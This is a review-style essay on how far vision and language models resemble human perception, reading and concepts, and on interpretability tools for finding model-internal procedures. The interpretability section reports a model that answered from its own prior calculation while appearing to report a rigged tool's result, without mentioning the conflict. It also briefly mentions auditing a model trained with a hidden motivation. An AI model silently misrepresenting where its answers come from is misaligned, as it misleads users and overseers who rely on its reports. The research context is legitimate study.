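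Similar errors do not prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different procedures.

### Accuracy and likeness in vision

Making vision networks larger does little to make their odd-one-out judgements more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many networks with the THINGS judgements, 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people. Agreement with people correlated only weakly (0.099) with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective agreed with people about equally well, although their ImageNet accuracies differed considerably. Changing the objective or the training data had a much larger effect. Models trained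 on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed with people more than those trained on ImageNet alone.

By other measures, networks have become less like people as they have become more accurate. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from online games in which people marked the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognize it. For 84 networks, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected each network's answers, correlated these maps with the human ones, and divided the correlation by the agreement among people.

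Even the networks at the more human-like end of this trade-off weren't very human-like. DenseNet121 scored highest for likeness, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, recognized 85.8% of ImageNet pictures but scored only 22% for likeness, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks scored no higher than a single generic map, the average of all the human ones, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

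Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found a similar pattern in monkeys. They used 135 networks to predict how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognizing objects, responded to pictures. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet generally made worse predictions. One with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons' responses as well as another with 84.9%. The experiment used only two monkeys and 14 pictures for each, although the monkeys saw every picture at many positions.

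*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks' predictions of these neurons at first improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose. At about 70% accuracy, the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, their predictions got worse. Two other benchmarks, one based on neurons and the other on the human maps, showed the same rise and fall. The shape resembles the right-hand part of Olah's curve, although his curve plots how easy a network is to interpret rather than how well it predicts a monkey's neurons.

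Linsley and colleagues suggest that the accurate networks found cues that animals don't use, such as background textures and watermarks. However, the networks' size, architecture and variety of training data didn't explain which of the more accurate ones predicted the neurons better.

### Errors under matched conditions

Some of the difference between networks and people comes from the way researchers test them. In a common benchmark of distorted pictures, people see each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they miss fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and did not retrain it.

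| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Much of the similarity between human errors and those of Imagen, an image generator, comes from a loss of detail. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking pictures in the same way raised OpenCLIP's consistency with human errors to 0.35. Other researchers had attributed the similarity to Imagen having learned to produce pictures.

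The blurred pictures made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like but lowered its accuracy by six points. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best combinations of accuracy and error consistency that any system could achieve on this benchmark. Error consistency can reach at most 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%, and it must fall towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. This trade-off is proven, but it follows from how the score works. Wolff and colleagues believe it also arises because a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't. Such a machine might instead use the same features more reliably. A person who looked at each picture for ten seconds would also make fewer mistakes, and so would have a lower ceiling on consistency with hurried viewers.

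Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty range for a typical score spans about 0.2, so small differences between models mean little. They find that the general gap between people and machines is real, but that many published differences between vision models are not statistically significant. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested models trained on huge web collections, reports consistencies with people between 0.15 and 0.45.

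More recent models complicate the pattern. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared people with 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On one task, naming the object in a black silhouette, 34 models were more accurate than the human observers. For 30 of these models, errors were less similar to people's errors than people's errors were to one another's. The similarity between people was 0.489, and the median for these 30 models was 78% of that. The other four matched or exceeded the human figure, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

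Across all the models, accuracy and error consistency had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, whereas a simple trade-off would produce a negative one. But there were only 80 silhouettes, so the exact order of the models is uncertain. The human observers also averaged only 72% accuracy, so a model could surpass them and still make many of their mistakes.

A model that resembled people on one task often differed from them on another. In a second task, models counted the colours in a scatterplot. People can keep track of only about 6 to 12 colours, but no type of model showed the same limit. A single score for how human a model's vision is would therefore be misleading.

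### Training models to be more human-like

Newer vision networks, like successive frontier language models, differ from older ones in several ways at once, so a correlation between accuracy and similarity to humans can't establish that higher accuracy makes a network less human-like. Many of the networks also share data and designs, so 135 of them provide far fewer than 135 independent observations. A better test is to deliberately make a network more human-like and see whether its performance falls.

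Fel and colleagues did this with a training method they call the neural harmonizer. It trains a network to classify pictures as usual, but also penalizes the network when its map of important pixels differs from people's. Each of the four networks they trained this way was more accurate and more human-like than the same design trained only to classify. Linsley and colleagues later found that six harmonized networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others they tested.

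These results show that accuracy and likeness to humans don't have to trade off for those designs. They don't show how harmonization would affect the most accurate network available. The harmonized networks also learned from human maps that ordinary training didn't use, so some of their gain in accuracy may have come from this extra information.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained networks on human similarity judgements. They suspected that networks were good at telling dog breeds apart but poor at capturing broader relationships, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One network, for example, placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background.

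The researchers adjusted one vision model until it reproduced people's odd-one-out choices well. That model then judged many new triplets of pictures, and other models learned to match its judgements. On triplets from very different categories, the other models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. People agreed with one another 62% of the time. The models can exceed that figure because their target was the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's.

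The models also performed better. When they had to learn new categories from a single labelled picture of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs chosen because they mislead networks, it rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. More human-like representations therefore helped, but these tests use categories that people defined, so a network that groups lizards with other animals, as people do, is more likely to give the expected answer. The same training might not help with a task such as predicting how proteins fold, where human categories don't determine success.

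In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models. The most human-like and the least human-like models learned well from few examples, while those in between did worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shaped relationship in their theoretical analysis.

In a simple trade-off, a model always loses performance as it becomes more human-like. On a U-shaped curve, this happens only on the left-hand side. There, making a model slightly more human-like may worsen it, even though making it much more human-like would improve it. If the curve is U-shaped, human-like representations are one way to learn efficiently, but not the only way. The two sides of a U can also cancel out and produce a correlation near zero, so a weak correlation, like the one for odd-one-out judgements, doesn't by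 itself show that human-likeness and performance are unrelated.

### Larger models and reading times

In language, researchers often compare how unexpected a word is to a model with how long people take to read it. The measure is surprisal:

*s*(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | the preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People generally take longer to read more surprising words. To test how well a model captures this, researchers predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, then add the model's surprisal values and measure how much the prediction improves.

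Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in larger models. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on data from people reading stories and newspaper editorials. In every family, predictions of reading times got worse with each increase in model size. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, reports that for most models of contemporary size, the fit peaks after about two billion word-pieces of training and then declines. So, as in vision, models first become more like people as their performance improves, and then less like them.

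The large models mispredicted reading times mainly for names, nouns and adjectives. They were trained on so much text that they assigned high probability to words that surprised ordinary readers, and so they underestimated how long people took to read them. This error doesn't require an alien way of reading, since a specialist would also be a poor guide to how quickly other people read about the subject.

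A later study rules out the explanation that large models predict reading times worse because they had memorized the test passages. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three small models on text that shared at most 11 consecutive word-pieces with any test passage. The larger of these models still predicted reading times worse on all five data sets. Deliberately training the models on the passages strengthened the effect.

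Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation. A reader's eyes usually stay on a word for less than a quarter of a second, and the brain has to begin planning the next movement even sooner. Readers may not have time to use the full meaning of the preceding text, so reading times might instead depend on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. When Michaelov and Levy tracked a family of models through training, the models fitted reading times best at about the stage when their predictions most resembled these statistics.

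If that is right, a large model's poor fit shows that it differs from the fast, shallow part of human reading, but it might resemble people more closely in how it understands a whole passage. The result is also a correlation, and both quantities could depend on something else that changes during training.

Another revision comes from *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), which calculates surprisal from a model's earlier layers as well as the usual last one. With the best of these layers, larger models fit human reading data as well as smaller ones or better. A model could therefore contain human-like predictions and refine them into less human-like ones before its output. Brain data give this idea some support, since *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes repeated findings that middle layers best match activity in the brain's language regions.

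The results of these comparisons also depend on which human data are used. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compared language models with versions further trained on pictures. The extra training improved predictions of when readers look back at earlier words, but made practically no difference to how well the models matched activity across the whole cortex. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) raises the possibility that the effect of model size also differs between genres of text.

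### How models and people group concepts

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people organize concepts, using more than 40 models and classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The study used an algorithm to group each model's vectors for the items, then measured how closely the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

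The models were much worse at typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the similarity of the vectors was below 0.2. This test examines vectors for words, so a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models compress their concepts. They scored a set of categories *C* for the items *X* by

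*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category)

The first term is the amount of information an item's category gives about which item it is. If eight items form two categories of four, learning the category narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. If each item has its own category, learning the category gives three bits. The second term is low when the items in a category have similar vectors, and β sets this term's weight. A low total means the categories are few and compact.

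The models' groupings always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less tidy categories that are useful for flexible reasoning. But the method favours the models, because the program that formed their groups works by reducing the squared distances in the second term, and people never chose their categories to do that. Models with lower totals also did not tend to do better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the experiment gives no reason to think that models become more capable by compressing concepts in a less human way. Shani and colleagues could test only models whose vectors were available, which excluded the leading closed models.

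### Whether likeness is the right goal

Neuroscientists have reason to want human-like models because they use them to study the brain. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, a post on the website of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Brian Cheung (2026) argues that for people who build AI systems, this likeness is useful only up to a point. He accepts that resembling people is a reasonable sign of competence while a machine is at or below human level. Beyond that level, he argues, forcing it to process information as people do would limit it to what people can achieve. His example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat a champion partly through a move that it estimated a human player would make only once in 10,000 games. Cheung would judge systems by whether they achieve goals we care about, such as cures and discoveries.

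The example shows that an unfamiliar move can be better than a familiar one, but not that human-like processing would have kept a player from finding it. A player who reasons in ordinary human concepts might find the same move by searching further ahead. The harmonized networks also became more accurate as they became more human-like, although their task was within human ability.

Measuring a model's likeness to people requires a fair comparison. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues for studying models with the methods that psychologists use on infants and animals. These subjects can't explain their reasoning in words, so researchers have to infer it from controlled experiments. Buckner makes a related case in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. Animal psychologists have long followed Morgan's canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a sophisticated mental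 process if a simpler one explains its behaviour. More recently, they have recognized the opposite mistake of denying animals an ability because they exercise it differently from people or under worse conditions.

Buckner applies this to the complaint that networks need far more examples than people do. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the infant's brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that what seems like one example could amount to tens of thousands.

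He makes a similar point about pictures that look meaningless to people but that networks confidently label as particular objects. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given the same kind of choice could often guess which label the network had picked. The network's label may reflect what the picture most resembles, whereas people normally say what they think it is. Researchers should therefore give people and networks the same question and options, and comparable information, before calling an error alien.

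## Studies of the procedures models have learned

Errors and similarity judgements can show that a model differs from people, but not which procedure it uses. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations. Some of the clearest results come from arithmetic, where a model can reach an ordinary answer by a method that nobody teaches.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 is 3 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours and then worked out its method. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead turns each number into an angle and combines the angles by trigonometry.

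The 12-hour clock is small enough to do by hand. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

cos 210° = −0.866, sin 210° = −0.5
cos 240° = −0.5, sin 240° = −0.866

Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

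The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or three o'clock. The angles add up to 450°, which has the same cosine and sine as 90°, so the procedure reaches three o'clock without subtracting 12.

To choose its answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours do nearly as well: 2 and 4 score 0.866 on the 12-hour clock, and on a 113-hour clock the neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore runs several clocks at different speeds and adds up the scores. Suppose a second clock moves 150° for every hour. The answer 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 now score −0.866, so their totals fall to zero. The closest rivals are then 1 and 5, with a total of 1 against 2 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds *k*, and its score for a candidate *c* was roughly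 proportional to

Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

The researchers found the five frequencies in the network's input weights and showed that products of sines and cosines closely matched the activity of most neurons. The network failed when they removed the five frequencies, but removing the others did no harm.

The procedure is unfamiliar, but every part of it is school mathematics. Experts needed a good deal of work to recognize it, even though the network was tiny and had a single, exactly defined task. Language models do something similar. Engels and others, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that they arrange the days of the week and the months in circles and use those circles for modular arithmetic.

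### Addition in a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method for 36 + 59 is less exotic. Lindsey and colleagues found that one path finds the last digit with something like a memorized table, in which a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" favours totals that end in 5. The other path roughly estimates the total. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Children also memorize that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the model's method is unfamiliar in that it never carries a 1, because the rough estimate accounts for the carry.

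According to Anthropic, the model nevertheless describes the school method because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations by whatever method worked.

In a later study, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to run code to solve a simple problem whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while it processed the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. A user would have thought the model was reporting the tool's result, but the number came from a calculation the model had made beforehand.

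### Sparse autoencoders

Studying one procedure at a time is slow, so researchers have built tools that search a network's activations for concepts. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector *x* and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x* = *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢ dᵢ* + *e*

Here *b* is a constant, each *dᵢ* is a direction, *fᵢ* is how strongly that direction is active, and *e* is whatever the sum leaves out. Training keeps *e* small and all but a few of the *fᵢ* at zero.

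Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training requires the directions to make sense to people. After training, a person or a language model names each direction based on the texts that activate it most. Researchers then test the name on new text, as Korznikov and colleagues did with neurons. A wrong name can pass this test if it describes something that tends to occur alongside what actually activates the direction.

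Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer with this method. The leftover *e* has proved harder to deal with. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When GPT-4 ran on only the part of those activations that the features captured, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a simple linear formula could predict about half of *e* from the original activation, and that larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones.

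If a sparse autoencoder keeps failing to reconstruct part of the activations in the same places, the missing part might contain concepts that nobody has named. The autoencoder's assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions might also be a poor one. The features it does capture need careful interpretation too. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which features tracked readable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

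### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the dictionary with English. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the network, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

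FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

Some of the descriptions led to findings that researchers could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model started writing in it. This led the team to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an AI investigator tried to uncover a hidden motivation that researchers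 had trained into a model. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool and in less than 3% without it.

The team also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese"), reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

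The descriptions often contain false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about broad themes were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several positions in the text were also more reliable. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

The tool has its own trade-off between performance and legibility. Good reconstruction does not require readable text, so the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalized it for drifting from their style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. Writing quality also declined in the successful runs. Part of that decline may be avoidable, because informal experiments with a different form of the reward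 produced clearer writing at the same FVE, although training was slower. The text was still not a secret code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

Šekrst and Geld object to reconstruction as a measure because a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. In one experiment, the prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as evidence about the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect if the activation held only a record of the instructions or an inclination towards certain outputs.

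In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the descriptions against known facts. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. So it held information that it couldn't report when asked directly, though the information was of a familiar kind.

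Bazzani and Mossing's results also support Šekrst and Geld. After the first 100 rounds of training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying the technique behind a mathematical answer. They suggest that details useful for rebuilding the vector may have replaced details useful to a reader.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which researchers have used to read latent reasoning, works poorly in a network's earlier layers, which represent information differently from the last ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation *h*_ℓ would change the network's final activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and average over a thousand texts:

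*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ]

They then multiply an activation by *J*_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, as the logit lens does. This turns the activation vector into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model write, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list reflects the activation's effect across many contexts, not just the present one.

Only about 25 of these word directions are usually active at once. Combinations of a few such directions make up what the researchers call the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations but has a large influence on reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions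 of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The team also tested whether other parts of the activation matter less, which these swaps do not show. They built vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also prevented the concept's J-space part from changing, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

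The lens also shows the order of a calculation. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything, 21 rose to the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 near the end. A pupil would take the same steps, so a model could work through a problem in a familiar order even if it does each addition in an unfamiliar way.

Much of what a model does barely involves the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the team suppressed the ten most active word directions at each position, the model kept its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions but, at the strongest setting, lost nearly all ability to answer two-step questions.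 Its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered immediately.

The part of the model's activity that corresponds to words carries much of its flexible reasoning. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds outside that part mostly track syntax and similar routine information, so they seem dull rather than alien.

The lens names only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how they are related. For example, it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" as separate words. In a broader test, which swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words failed especially often. In roughly the first third of the network the lists are mostly noise, and even in later layers some contain words that the researchers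 cannot make sense of. These words may also be noise, or they may reflect concepts without a one-word name or real content that nobody has recognized. Gurnee and colleagues have not systematically studied how often such lists occur.

### Why the tools find familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues compare the results of interpretability research to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many planets. They think alien concepts in neural networks could also have gone unseen, because most methods start from human labels. To train a probe, which detects a property in a network's activations, someone has to label examples of that property. Other methods compare a network's units with a fixed list of concepts or start from a written description of a personality trait. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers usually judge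 it by how many of its findings they can name.

A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels, so directions that nobody can name stay in the dictionary, and researchers could count them. A natural language autoencoder has to describe activations in English. If an activation had no English equivalent, the description could only be approximate, and the rest would be part of the 20% to 40% of variance that the tool fails to explain. The Jacobian lens can only return words already in the model's vocabulary. Neither of the last two tools could identify an alien concept directly, although an unexplained remainder or a baffling list of words might be a sign of one.

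The argument weakens the evidence that alien concepts are absent, but it isn't evidence that they are present. It also doesn't undermine the causal tests. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer, so the model was using that familiar concept, regardless of how the researchers chose to look for it.

### Identifying a representation before naming it

To get round the bias, Pierucci and colleagues propose to leave naming until last. Once researchers had found a recurring structure in the activations, they would change it and measure some consequence *Y*. If *Z* is the state of the structure, the test is whether

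*P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + δ)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

where "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance alters a model's output. They would also run this test on new data, because anyone who searches through thousands of structures and outcomes will find some striking coincidences.

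A Bayes factor can express the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the results if the structure has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if it doesn't. A factor of 8 means the results are eight times as probable if the structure has such an effect. Researchers can choose any consequence *Y*, however odd, as long as they define it beforehand. For example, *Y* could be a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter *a*.

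Next they would identify which other representations lie near the structure and which transformations leave it unchanged. They would try to describe it in human terms only after that.

No one has yet confirmed an example of an alien concept, and counting possible distinctions cannot confirm one. Pierucci and colleagues describe only hypothetical cases. Their "echoid" makes distant words share a letter, a rule that is arbitrary but easy to state. Their "latent attractor" draws apparently unrelated inputs towards the same region of the activations for no identifiable reason.

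Modular addition illustrates a difficulty with the final step. Before anyone recognized the trigonometry, the network's five frequencies would have met most of these criteria, because they were stable, the network's answers depended on them, and the individual neurons had no obvious meaning. Once somebody recognized it, the frequencies stopped being candidates for an alien concept. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, but they don't specify how much effort at interpretation must fail before a structure counts as alien. In practice the label would be provisional. Researchers could still use the protocol to monitor or alter a structure that affects behaviour without knowing what it means.

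### New words for model concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose naming any concepts that models use but people lack. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people need new words both for machine concepts and for human concepts they want machines to learn. A good word is general enough to reuse but detailed enough to be informative.

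In one method, researchers add a word for a concept to the model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents the word, using examples of the concept. The other weights don't change, so the model behaves as before unless someone uses the word. In the first tests, researchers used one new word to control the length of replies and another to make the model's answers more varied.

A follow-up by Hewitt and others, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), covered more concepts, including flattery and deliberately incorrect answers. The researchers also asked the model to explain each new word in ordinary language, then tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Some explanations passed. The team also found what it calls machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated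 to the concept but produce the same behaviour. For a word that stood for very short answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack" answer shortened its replies.

The researchers chose nearly all of these concepts themselves, and people already have words for length and flattery. The results therefore show that a new word can steer a model, but not that it can convey a concept people didn't have. The machine-only synonyms come closer to showing this, because the model treats a familiar word in a way that dictionaries don't record. Researchers would also need to show that people can learn to use a word for an unfamiliar concept. So far, they have mainly tested whether people can learn such concepts by other means, such as teaching chess concepts to grandmasters.

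## Superhuman results and what people could learn from them

AlphaZero's results show that the self-taught program plays chess far better than any person, but a player who loses to it may still not see why its moves work. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether top players could learn concepts from AlphaZero's network that people didn't already have.

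### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that explores possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation the search selected with one it rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations, using as few of the activations as possible, along which positions in the selected line scored higher at every move. For example, positions in the selected line might score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1, while those in the rejected line score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Such a direction may represent something that AlphaZero's plan depends on.

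Many such directions would be accidents or represent ideas players already know, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected positions that scored highly on it and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the full version's moves in some of them. They kept the concept if this also improved the weaker version's choices in positions it hadn't seen. To test whether a concept was new, they extracted one set of patterns from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and another from its activations on human games. A concept counted as new if the first set could reproduce it more accurately than the second.

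Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and attempted new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Schut and colleagues, writing in *PNAS* in 2025, conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that goes beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

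With only four players, all of them could have improved by luck. The chance of that would be about 1 in 16 if each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time. Practice could also have helped, and telling its effect apart from that of the concepts would require a comparison with grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Correct moves also don't prove that a player learned the network's concept, since a different idea could lead to the same moves.

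The teachability filter also limits the conclusion, because grandmasters saw only concepts that one network could teach to another. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn from some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them people could learn from. The novelty filter compares two sets of games rather than testing what players know, so it could let through an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use.

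### Human Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 per human move.

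Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They more often played moves nobody had played before in the same situation, and these moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

Some of this improvement may be imitation. The first professional to copy a program's unusual opening move would get credit for both novelty and quality, even without understanding the move. A program graded the moves, and it would probably give high scores to those that players had memorized from similar programs. Better play in positions no one could have prepared for would be stronger evidence of understanding. Researchers have also found that superhuman Go programs have blind spots that no strong human player has.

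### Machine-designed detectors

A gravitational-wave detector uses laser light to measure tiny changes in the distances between mirrors. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues describe a program that searches for better arrangements of the parts. Trying every combination would take too long, so they turned most of the choices into settings that the program could adjust gradually. For example, it can in effect remove a mirror by reducing its reflectivity little by little to zero.

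The researchers published the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, a collection of 50 designs that outperformed human ones in simulation. A physicist can check such a design without knowing why it works by running it in the simulator, but the check is only as reliable as the simulator.

To understand the designs, Krenn and colleagues pruned the parts that contributed little and worked out what the rest did. They linked some of the designs' working principles to known physical effects and identified ideas that people had never explored. They hope other physicists will find more in the collection. Removing a part that contributes nothing makes a design easier to follow without making the detector worse, so the first version a search produces can be harder to understand than its performance requires.

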